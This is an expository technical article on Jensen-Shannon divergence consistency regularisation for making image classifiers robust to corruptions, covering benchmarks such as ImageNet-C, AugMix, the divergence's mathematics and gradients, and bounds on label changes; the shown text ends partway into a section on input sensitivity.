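# Consistency regularisation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence: how it makes image classifiers more robust and how it combines with data augmentation

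## Image corruptions, data augmentation and the idea of consistent predictions

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Consistency regularisation adds a second penalty to the network's training loss, alongside the usual one for wrong answers. This penalty, the consistency term, grows as the network's predictions for an original image and for altered copies of it differ more. The best-known version measures the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Researchers use it mainly to keep classifiers accurate on noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded images.

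In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) report that VGG-16, a widely used network, correctly classified a photograph of a Persian cat, but labelled it "toy poodle" after a small amount of Gaussian blur and "chow-chow" after a little random noise. JPEG compression and lower contrast did not change the correct prediction. Across four networks and 10,000 test images, accuracy likewise dropped quickly under blur and noise, and far more slowly under compression and contrast changes. Near the top of the noise range, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still recognise the images easily.

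### Class probabilities, cross-entropy and augmentation

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into class probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}},$$

which are positive and sum to one. The class with the largest probability is the network's answer.

Cross-entropy measures how badly these probabilities fit the correct label. For an image with one correct class $y$, it is $-\log p_y$. If the correct class has probability 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that lower the average loss over the training images.

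The cross-entropy loss depends on the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it can rise before the predicted class changes. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, applied a heavy defocus blur to ImageNet photographs and found that VGG-16's average cross-entropy rose from 1.21 to 3.87. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the classes, rose from 1.18 to 3.80. So the network made more mistakes on blurred images and was also less confident in its predictions.

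Cross-entropy scores each image separately, but some failures only appear when predictions for two images are compared. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames that look identical to a human. A strong classifier of the time gave "fox" a probability of 27% on one and 63% on the other. A program that requires a probability above 50% to accept a label would detect the fox in only one of the two frames.

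The standard remedy for fragile predictions is augmentation: random changes to the training images, such as small rotations, crops or flips, that should leave the correct label unchanged. The network receives the altered copy together with the original's label and trains on it like any other example. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, write this out next to the alternative. Take $N$ clean images $x_i$ (images before any such change) with labels $y_i$, and $\alpha$ augmented copies $x_{i,j}$ of each. Ordinary augmentation minimises

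$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{\alpha} \ell(h(x_{i,j}), y_i),$$

where $h$ is the network and $\ell$ the classification loss. Consistency regularisation puts something else in place of the second sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{\alpha} \varrho\big(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_{i,j})\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is the network's representation of an image, which can be an inner layer or the class probabilities, $\varrho$ is a measure of distance, and the consistency weight $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts. In the first loss, only their shared label connects a copy to its original, as it would connect two different photographs of cats. The second loss compares them directly without needing a label, so it also works on unlabelled images. A training loss can contain both.

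### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted a fixed test that would stop researchers from picking the distortions that flattered their own method. Their ImageNet-C starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training photographs, and applies 15 types of artificial corruption:

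- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same scheme to the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are 32 by 32 pixels and fall into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on any of the 15 types, because the benchmark is meant to estimate performance on corruptions the network has not seen. They supply four other types for tuning, including speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022) report in *NoisyMix* that a standard ResNet-50, the usual network in this literature, loses over 35 percentage points of accuracy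 on the corrupted images.

On the CIFAR versions researchers normally report the plain corruption error, the share of wrong answers averaged over all types and severities. ImageNet-C has a normalised score. If $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error for that type is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

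and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet, an early deep network, serves as the reference because some corruptions are harder than others (fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does), and dividing by its errors puts them on a similar footing. AlexNet itself scores 100 by construction. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with a low of 57 on brightness and a high of 89 on glass blur.

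Any baseline would serve, as Hendrycks and Dietterich remark, but the choice changes the numbers. With ResNet-50 as the reference, the same ResNet-50 would score 100 instead of 76.7. No single factor converts one scale into the other either, because the division happens separately for each corruption type, before the averaging. Even the order of two networks can change. In this invented example with two corruption types, network A wins under one reference and network B under the other:

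| | Error on noise | Error on blur | Score if the reference errs on 60% (noise) and 90% (blur) | Score if the reference errs on 90% (noise) and 60% (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 30% | 60% | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Network B | 50% | 44% | 66.1 | 64.4 |

Two papers' mCE figures are therefore comparable only if both used the same reference errors.

A low mCE can also come from accuracy on clean images rather than from robustness. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each corrupted error, for both the network and AlexNet, before dividing. ResNet-50 has a much better mCE than AlexNet, but its relative mCE is 105.0, which means that corruption increased its error slightly more than it increased AlexNet's. Its better mCE is due to its lower clean error, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A training method's corruption error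 should therefore be read alongside its clean accuracy.

ImageNet-P, from the same paper, tests stability instead of correctness. It consists of sequences of more than 30 frames in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding one pixel at a time or growing a little brighter. The flip probability is the chance that the network's top answer differs between two neighbouring frames (in the noise sequences, between a noisy frame and the clean first one). Dividing it by AlexNet's value gives the flip rate. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time when the only change was a slight rescaling. A network that gave the same wrong answer throughout a sequence would have a flip probability of zero, so the measure means little without an accuracy figure. Of these tests, ImageNet-P is still the closest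 to what a consistency term penalises.

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) gathered 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr, and had paid annotators and then graduate students remove mistakes. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they reported that ResNet-50's error was 7.9% on ordinary photographs of those classes and 63.9% on the renditions. They also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs to check whether artificial blur is a good substitute for real blur, and found that performance on the two was correlated.

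### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Training a classifier on blurred images works well for the same kind of blur. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50-type networks from scratch on one distortion at a time, using 16 broad classes such as dog, car and chair. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on, but the training mostly didn't help with other distortions and sometimes made performance worse. The failure was starkest for two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, and the reverse was also true.

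More variety in the training images did not fix this by itself. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out a different one of the two noise types each time. Both networks did well on the kinds of image they had trained on but reached only 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise. Chance is about 6%, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70%.

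Vasiljevic and colleagues report more encouraging results with blur. They briefly fine-tuned a trained VGG-16 on a mixture of sharp and defocused images. Top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five most probable) rose from 61% to 87% on heavy defocus blur, with almost no loss of accuracy on sharp images. It also rose from 69% to 81% on camera shake, which the mixture did not contain, but fell from 83% to 81% on horizontal motion blur. They attribute this to a difference in image statistics, since defocus removes fine detail in every direction and motion blur removes it along only one. Training on camera shake, whose paths run in all directions, did improve accuracy on horizontal motion blur.

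Training on distorted images therefore seems to protect a network only to the extent that new distortions resemble the old ones, which is of little use when nobody knows what distortions a new camera or different weather will cause. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) interpret both sets of results as memorisation: the network learns the properties of the particular distortion instead of learning to ignore distortion in general. This describes the noise results fairly but is somewhat too strong for the blur results. It suggests two remedies. One is to vary the augmentations so much that there is no fixed pattern to memorise. The other is to train the network directly to keep its prediction the same when the image changes but its content does not.

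### Consistency training before AugMix

The second remedy is older than the corruption benchmarks, and its inventors mostly intended it for other uses. Yang and colleagues trace it to *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* by Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), who compared the outputs of randomly perturbed copies of one network to regularise it and to learn from unlabelled data. The perturbation could be dropout, which switches off random units during training. On handwritten digits, their penalty for disagreement between copies gave an error of 1.08%, nearly as low as the 1.05% of ordinary dropout, which trains the perturbed copies on labels. Their method applied the label loss only to the unperturbed network.

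Stability training, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, compares a clean image with a copy that carries Gaussian pixel noise, so that everyday processing such as compression, rescaling and cropping will not change the output. The label loss applies only to the clean image because ordinary training on noisy copies caused underfitting. An image-ranking network trained that way saw its score fall from 7,312 to 5,065 at the strongest noise setting, and leaving the copies out of the main task avoided this. Stability training also made the networks better at recognising near-duplicates after compression, rescaling and cropping, which is some evidence that it protects against distortions not used in training, although these are mild ones.

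In semi-supervised learning, where most of the training images have no labels, comparing predictions for the same image lets the network learn from the unlabelled ones. *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen, 2016) compares the predictions from several random passes of the same image through the network. With 100 labelled digits, this reduced the error from 5.44% to 0.76%. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) compares either the predictions from two such passes, or the current prediction with a running average of earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the two-pass version reduced the error from 34.85% to 12.36%. With all 50,000 labels, the error fell only from 6.05% to 5.56%, so the gain on clean images is small when labels are plentiful.

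A network that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly consistent but useless. Laine and Aila also found that their network got stuck in a solution like this unless they raised the consistency weight slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the training data.

The last of these precursors comes from security research. To defend against adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to cause a mistake, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, compared the logits of each clean image with those of its adversarial copy. On ImageNet, accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, but other researchers soon found a way around the defence. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless tested how a network trained this way handled ordinary perturbations, using a small-image version of ImageNet-P, and its flip probability was 41%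 lower in relative terms.

In one control experiment, Kannan and colleagues penalised differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images. The images usually belonged to different classes, so there was no reason to want their predictions to agree, but the penalty still gave a good deal of robustness to attacks on two digit datasets. Kannan and colleagues guessed that it simply kept the logits small and so discouraged overconfidence. On one of the datasets, directly penalising the size of the logits worked even better. Some of the benefit of a consistency term may therefore come from something other than making predictions consistent.

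*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared the penalty with ordinary augmentation on ImageNet. Stability training matched or beat augmentation on specific distortions, and it was more robust to types and strengths of distortion absent from training. AugMix, which appeared in December 2019, combined the two methods by penalising disagreement, measured with the JSD, among the predictions for a clean image and two heavily randomised augmentations of it.

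## The Jensen-Shannon divergence between predictions

A consistency term has to turn the disagreement between several predictions into one number. The JSD does this by comparing each prediction with the average of them all, using the KL divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same $K$ classes,

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Classes with $p_k = 0$ add nothing to the sum. The sum is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If $p$ puts all its probability on the correct class $y$, the sum reduces to $-\ln q_y$, which is the cross-entropy.

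KL divergence has two drawbacks as a measure of disagreement between views. First, its value depends on the order of the two distributions. With $p = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $q = (0.99, 0.01)$, it is 1.61 nats from $p$ to $q$ but 0.64 from $q$ to $p$. Second, it has no upper limit. The 1.61 grows as the 0.01 in $q$ shrinks, and becomes infinite when that entry reaches zero. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) includes this infinite case in its general definition. A softmax never outputs zero in exact arithmetic, but floating-point rounding can produce one.

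### Comparing each view with the average

The JSD avoids both problems because it never sets one prediction directly against another. It takes the average of the two, $M = (p+q)/2$, and then the mean of their divergences from it:

$$JSD(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(p\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(q\,\|\,M).$$

Lin introduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence in *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy* (1991) and extended it to any number of distributions. Sibson had arrived at the same quantity in 1969, as a special case of what he called the information radius. According to *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions* (2020), the name refers to Jensen's inequality, which, when applied to Shannon's entropy, shows that the divergence cannot be negative.

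For $n$ views with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and average $M$, the definition has two equivalent forms:

$$JSD(p_1, \dots, p_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} KL(p_i\,\|\,M) = H(M) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i),$$

where $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ is the entropy. To get from the first form to the second, split each logarithm into $\ln p_{ik} - \ln M_k$, with $p_{ik}$ the probability that view $i$ gives to class $k$. The first parts add up to minus the mean entropy of the views. In the second parts, averaging over the views turns $p_{ik}$ into $M_k$, which leaves $H(M)$.

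In the entropy form, the JSD is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If three predictions confidently favour three different classes, each has low entropy but their average has high entropy, so the JSD is large. Three identical predictions give a JSD of zero however uncertain they are, so the term does not penalise uncertainty that the predictions share.

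For the three views of AugMix, the training loss of Hendrycks and colleagues is

$$-\ln p_{1y} + \lambda\, JSD(p_1, p_2, p_3),$$

in which view 1 is the clean image and only that view meets the label. Suppose there are three classes and the network makes these predictions:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy | KL divergence to $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 (clean) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.121 |
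| View 2 (augmented) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 | 0.003 |
| View 3 (augmented) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.030 | 0.145 |
| Average $M$ | 0.567 | 0.317 | 0.117 | 0.937 | |

The mean of the last column is 0.090 nats. Subtracting the mean entropy of the three views from the entropy of their average prediction gives the same figure, $0.937 - 0.847 = 0.090$. View 2 contributes almost nothing because its prediction is close to the average.

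If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy on the clean view is $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$, more than twice the JSD of 0.090. The loss, however, multiplies the JSD by a consistency weight. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) gives this weight as 12 in AugMix and adopts the same value. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) also uses 12 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that weight, the consistency term is 1.08, nearly five times the cross-entropy. The two terms would be equal at a JSD of 0.019.

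### How much one label reveals about the view

The JSD can also be interpreted in terms of information. Suppose someone picks one of the three views at random, draws a class label according to that view's probabilities, and announces only the label. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the JSD in their loss as the average amount of information that the label gives about which view was picked. *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) also gives an information-theoretic interpretation, along with one from statistical physics and one from mathematical statistics.

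In the example, each view starts with a probability of one third. If the label is class 1, the probability that it came from the clean view rises to $0.8/1.7$, or 47%. If the label is class 3, the clean view's probability drops to 14% and view 3's rises to 57%. Averaged over the labels, learning the label reduces uncertainty about the view by 0.090 nats, about 8% of the initial $\ln 3 = 1.099$ nats. When all the views produce the same prediction, the label gives no information about the view and the JSD is zero.

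An upper bound follows directly. A label cannot remove more uncertainty about the view than there was, which is $\ln n$ for $n$ equally likely views. Nor can it convey more information than a choice among $K$ classes can hold, which is $\ln K$. So

$$JSD(p_1, \dots, p_n) \le \min(\ln n, \ln K).$$

Hendrycks and colleagues state only the second limit, the logarithm of the number of classes. It is correct, but $\ln 3$ is tighter for every benchmark in this literature. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, the second limit is 6.91, whereas the JSD of three views can never exceed 1.10. Multiplied by $\lambda = 12$, these limits become 82.9 and 13.2.

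The JSD approaches $\ln 3$ when the network assigns nearly all the probability to a different class for each view. A more likely failure is that the network confidently predicts one class for two views and another class for the third, which gives a JSD of 0.64, or 7.6 after weighting. For two distributions the maximum is $\ln 2$, and *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that they reach it only if no class has nonzero probability in both.

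### Symmetry, zeros and distance

With equal weights, the JSD stays the same when the views are swapped. Training moves the clean and augmented predictions towards each other, rather than holding one fixed as a target. A $KL(\text{clean}\,\|\,\text{augmented})$ penalty would treat the clean prediction as the reference, which seems natural if the network usually classifies clean images more accurately. In AugMix, only the cross-entropy term treats the clean view differently from the augmented ones.

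Zeros are harmless because the average includes every view. $M_k$ is always at least $p_{ik}/n$, so the ratio inside each logarithm is never more than $n$, and no single KL divergence to $M$ can exceed $\ln n$. An implementation of the AugMix loss on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, still raises any entry of $M$ below $10^{-7}$ to that value before taking the logarithm. This guards against a probability rounding to zero in every view at once, which would make the computer take the logarithm of zero. A comment in the code says the step stops the KL divergence from exploding, but the bound already rules that out mathematically.

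*Lectures on Entropy* proves that the square root of the JSD between two distributions is a metric, while the JSD itself is not. Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced a closely related metric in *A new metric for probability distributions*. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from $p$ to $r$ is never greater than the total distance through a third point $q$. The JSD violates this inequality when $p = (1, 0)$, $q = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $r = (0, 1)$, because the JSD from $p$ to $r$ is 0.693 but the two steps through $q$ add up to only 0.432. With square roots, the direct distance is 0.833 and the distance through $q$ is 0.929, which satisfies the inequality.

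This property matters less for training than the others. It guarantees that if two augmented predictions are both close to the clean one, they are also close to each other. But the loss contains the JSD and not its root, and the three-view form is not a distance between two points. Using the root would also change the penalty near agreement, because the JSD's gradient shrinks as the predictions converge, whereas the root has a corner at zero, like an absolute value. *Lectures on Entropy* gives another inequality that is more useful in practice: the JSD of two distributions is at least one eighth of the square of the sum of their absolute differences. A small JSD therefore means that no class probability differs much between the two predictions, which connects it to unchanged labels.

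### The pull on each view

Gradient descent acts on the slope of the penalty, so its slope matters more than its size. Start with the derivative of the JSD with respect to one probability, $p_{ik}$. This probability appears directly in $KL(p_i\,\|\,M)$, which contributes $\frac{1}{n}\left[\ln(p_{ik}/M_k) + 1\right]$. It also changes $M_k$ and, through it, the divergences of all the views, which contributes exactly $-\frac{1}{n}$. The constants cancel:

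$$\frac{\partial JSD}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{p_{ik}}{M_k}.$$

The network controls its probabilities through the logits $z_{ik}$. For a softmax, $\partial p_{il}/\partial z_{ik}$ equals $p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})$ when $l = k$ and $-p_{il}\,p_{ik}$ otherwise. Multiplying and summing over the classes $l$ gives

$$\frac{\partial JSD}{\partial z_{ik}} = \frac{1}{n}\, p_{ik}\left[\ln\frac{p_{ik}}{M_k} - KL(p_i\,\|\,M)\right].$$

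If a program treated $M$ as fixed, ignoring the second contribution, the gradients would be identical, because the leftover constant would be the same for every class and the softmax step would remove it.

For the three predictions in the example, multiplying by 12 gives these slopes:

| | Class 1 logit | Class 2 logit | Class 3 logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 (clean) | +0.71 | −0.52 | −0.19 |
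| View 2 (augmented) | +0.13 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| View 3 (augmented) | −0.94 | +0.62 | +0.31 |

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its slope. The consistency term raises the class 1 logit most in view 3, which gave class 1 less probability than the other views did. It lowers the clean view's class 1 logit, even if class 1 is correct. The cross-entropy raises that logit, but its slope is only −0.20, so the combined effect at this point is to lower it. These figures assume that each view's logits can change separately. In practice, one set of weights produces them all, and a change that improves the prediction for view 3 will often improve the one for the clean view too.

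The factor $p_{ik}$ in front of the bracket has a surprising effect when two views disagree strongly. Take two classes, a clean view that gives class 1 a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$, and an augmented view that gives it only $\varepsilon$. The slope of the two-view JSD for the augmented view's class 1 logit is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

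which goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The divergence $KL(\text{clean}\,\|\,\text{augmented})$ behaves quite differently. Only the part $-\sum_k p_{\text{clean},k} \ln p_{\text{aug},k}$ depends on the augmented logits. This is a cross-entropy with the clean prediction in place of the label, and its slope is simply $p_{\text{aug},k} - p_{\text{clean},k}$.

| Probability of class 1 (clean, augmented) | JSD | Slope of JSD | KL(clean‖augmented) | Slope of KL |
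|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.082 | −0.089 | 0.34 | −0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | −0.099 | 1.76 | −0.80 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.637 | −0.023 | 4.50 | −0.98 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.685 | −0.003 | 6.89 | −1.00 |

The gradient of the JSD with respect to each logit is largest, at about 0.11, when each view gives its preferred class a probability of roughly 0.82. As that probability increases further, the JSD continues to rise towards its maximum of $\ln 2$, but the gradient shrinks, so training does less to reduce the penalty. A larger consistency weight scales every gradient by the same factor and doesn't change this pattern.

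The pull also weakens when the augmented view spreads its prediction over many classes, even if it doesn't confidently contradict the clean view. Vasiljevic and colleagues found that blur spreads a network's predictions over more classes, and a badly damaged view may well produce a nearly uniform prediction. Suppose the clean view is certain of one class out of 1,000 and the augmented view gives every class 0.001. The slope of the two-view JSD for the clean view's class is then about −0.003, compared with −0.999 for the KL divergence. With ten classes and a uniform 0.1, the JSD slope is −0.11, close to the steepest slope in the two-class case. The pull therefore weakens when the augmented view gives very little probability to the clean view's class, however it distributes the rest.

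A weak pull is an advantage when augmentation has ruined a view, for instance by shifting the object out of the frame. The KL penalty would keep training the network to predict a class confidently from an image that no longer shows the object. But the JSD does not distinguish ruined views from difficult ones. If an augmented image still clearly shows a cat and the network confidently predicts a dog, the consistency term hardly corrects the error, and AugMix has no label loss on augmented views to correct it. Determining which effect is larger in practice requires experiments that compare divergences on the same augmentations.

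The consistency term contains no label, so a wrong label can affect it only through the clean prediction. If the network has memorised a wrong label for the clean image but confidently recognises the true class in the augmented view, the JSD moves neither prediction much. By contrast, $KL(\text{clean}\,\|\,\text{augmented})$ pushes the augmented prediction towards the wrong label at nearly full strength and has little effect on the clean prediction.

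Earlier in training, before the network is so certain, the JSD does work against memorisation, because it pulls the clean prediction back towards the augmented ones. In the three-view example, this pull was more than three times as strong as the label's. If the label is correct, the same pull slows learning. There is some evidence that predictions tend to differ more between views when an image is mislabelled. In *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Englesson and Azizpour (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with some labels deliberately changed and checked how often two altered copies of a training image received the same predicted class. As the networks overfitted, this agreement fell further for the mislabelled images than for the others. This led them to replace the cross-entropy itself with a generalised JSD that includes the label.

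### When the predictions nearly agree

Once the network gives similar predictions for all views, a much simpler formula describes the penalty. Write $p_{ik} = M_k + d_{ik}$, where $d_{ik}$ is the small deviation of view $i$ from the average. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives

$$(M_k + d_{ik})\ln\left(1 + \frac{d_{ik}}{M_k}\right) \approx d_{ik} + \frac{d_{ik}^2}{2M_k}.$$

The deviations of each view sum to zero over the classes, because both $p_i$ and $M$ sum to one, so the first term disappears. Averaging the second over the views leaves

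$$JSD(p_1, \dots, p_n) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_{ik})}{M_k},$$

where $\operatorname{Var}_i(p_{ik})$ is the variance of the class $k$ probability across the views (dividing by $n$). For two equally weighted distributions this is the leading term of the series that Raj and Wiggins (2008), in *A non-negative expansion for small Jensen-Shannon Divergences*, derived. It is also a form of the chi-squared distance, whose square root Endres and Schindelin identify as the approximation to their metric. The formula works well even for fairly large differences: in the three-view example it gives 0.086 instead of 0.090.

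When the predictions nearly agree, the consistency term acts as a variance penalty, so halving all the deviations cuts it to a quarter. Dividing by $M_k$ gives more weight to unlikely classes. If two views give one class probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 and another class 0.50 and 0.52, the gap is the same, but the first class adds about 25 times as much to the penalty.

Raj and Wiggins wanted the series because the entropy form subtracts two nearly equal numbers when the distributions are close, and rounding errors can then be larger than the true result. In their MATLAB tests, this form returned negative values once the relative differences had shrunk to about one in a million. Neural networks usually train at lower numerical precision than MATLAB's default, so the problem should begin at larger differences. A tiny negative number does no harm in a sum of losses, but a program that takes its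 square root will fail.

The same approximation works for logits. Let $\delta_{ik}$ be the difference between view $i$'s logit for class $k$ and the average of that logit over the views, and let $\bar\delta_i = \sum_k M_k \delta_{ik}$. Then

$$JSD(p_1, \dots, p_n) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} M_k\left(\delta_{ik} - \bar\delta_i\right)^2.$$

Approximations to the JSD are also used outside training. *Favour* (Ahle, Karimi and Tang, 2023) includes one among its fast methods for estimating how uncertain a network is without running it many times.

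The adversarial logit pairing of Kannan and colleagues penalises every difference between raw logits, including a constant added to all of them, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Such a constant does not affect the JSD, which also gives little weight to the logits of classes that the network rates very unlikely. The two penalties also respond differently to confidence. If two views give class 1 probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, their JSD is 0.024. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises both probabilities above 0.98 and lowers the JSD to 0.006, while the squared differences between the logits grow a hundredfold. The suspicion that logit pairing helped partly by keeping logits small therefore does not apply directly to the JSD, because a network can also reduce the JSD by becoming more confident in an answer that its views already share.

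## Why penalising disagreement improves robustness

A classifier that mislabels a corrupted image either had the clean image wrong already or changed its answer because of the corruption. Write $F(x)$ for the class it predicts for a clean image $x$, $x'$ for a perturbed copy and $y$ for the correct class. Then

$$P(F(x') \neq y) \le P(F(x) \neq y) + P(F(x) \neq F(x')).$$

The error on perturbed images is at most the clean error plus the probability that the perturbation changes the predicted label. It can be lower than this sum, because some perturbations turn a wrong answer into the right one or into another wrong one. An ordinary ResNet-50 loses over 35 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C, so at least 35% of the corrupted images must get a different predicted label from their clean originals. Cross-entropy on clean images reduces the clean error but doesn't directly reduce these label changes,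 so the consistency term is added to do that.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a two-class classifier's error under attack exactly into two parts. This robust error is the probability that some perturbation of an image, up to a fixed size, makes the classifier wrong. It equals the clean error plus the boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier is right on the clean image but some allowed perturbation flips its answer. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the same sum for any number of classes.

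TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, has the same two-part form as the AugMix loss, adding to the classification loss a penalty for the difference between the predictions for the clean image and the worst nearby image. TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under attack, compared with at most about 47% for a group of earlier defences. AugMix draws its augmentations at random instead of searching for the worst one, so the relevant quantity is the average probability of a label change, as in the inequality above. This average suits corruptions because no attacker chooses them.

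### From a small divergence to an unchanged label

Gradient descent cannot minimise label changes directly, because the predicted label changes in jumps and so gives no useful gradient. The JSD is a smooth substitute, and if it is small enough, the label cannot have changed.

Suppose the clean prediction $p$ gives its top class $a$ a probability at least $m$ higher than any other class. Suppose also that the prediction $q$ for an augmented view favours a different class $b$. Then $p_a - p_b \ge m$ and $q_b - q_a \ge 0$. Adding these gives

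$$(p_a - q_a) + (q_b - p_b) \ge m.$$

So the L1 distance between the predictions, $\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$, is at least $m$. The inequality from *Lectures on Entropy* puts the JSD at no less than one eighth of the square of this distance. Therefore

$$JSD(p, q) < \frac{m^2}{8} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{both views have the same predicted label.}$$

For three equally weighted views, the threshold is $m^2/12$. If the clean view and one augmented view predict different classes, their L1 distances from the average sum to at least $m$, so the squares of those distances sum to at least $m^2/2$. The third view may equal the average and add nothing to this sum. By Pinsker's inequality, each view's KL divergence to the average is at least half its squared L1 distance, so the mean divergence over the three views is at least $m^2/12$.

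In the earlier three-class example, the classifier gave the clean view probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the margin $m$ is 0.65 and the two-view threshold is 0.053. View 2 has a JSD of 0.024 from the clean view, which is below the threshold, and keeps the label, while View 3 has a JSD of 0.133, which is above it, and changes the label. The three-view JSD of 0.090 is also above its threshold of 0.035.

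The predicted label can stay the same even when the JSD is above the threshold. If the prediction moves from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.40), the network is less confident but still predicts the same class, although the JSD is 0.143 and the threshold is 0.120. With two classes, though, the threshold is not much lower than it needs to be. If the clean prediction is (0.80, 0.20), the label cannot change until the prediction reaches (0.50, 0.50), where the JSD is 0.051 and the threshold is 0.045.

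Training lowers the average JSD, not the JSD of every image, but a bound on the average follows easily. A label can change only if the clean margin is below $m$ or the JSD is at least $m^2/8$. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a given value when its average is known, so for any $m$,

$$P(F(x) \neq F(x')) \le P(\text{margin} < m) + \frac{8\,\mathbb{E}[JSD(p, q)]}{m^2}.$$

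If 10% of clean images have margins below 0.5 and the average JSD is 0.005, at most $10 + 16 = 26\%$ of labels can change. The real figure may be much lower, because Markov's inequality allows for the least favourable spread of JSD values. Halving the average JSD would cut the 16 to 8 but leave the 10 unchanged. Wider margins come mainly from the cross-entropy term, so both terms of the loss help lower the bound.

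### Sensitivity to small changes in the image

The label bound holds for perturbations of any size. For small perturbations, the consistency term can also be interpreted as a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input.

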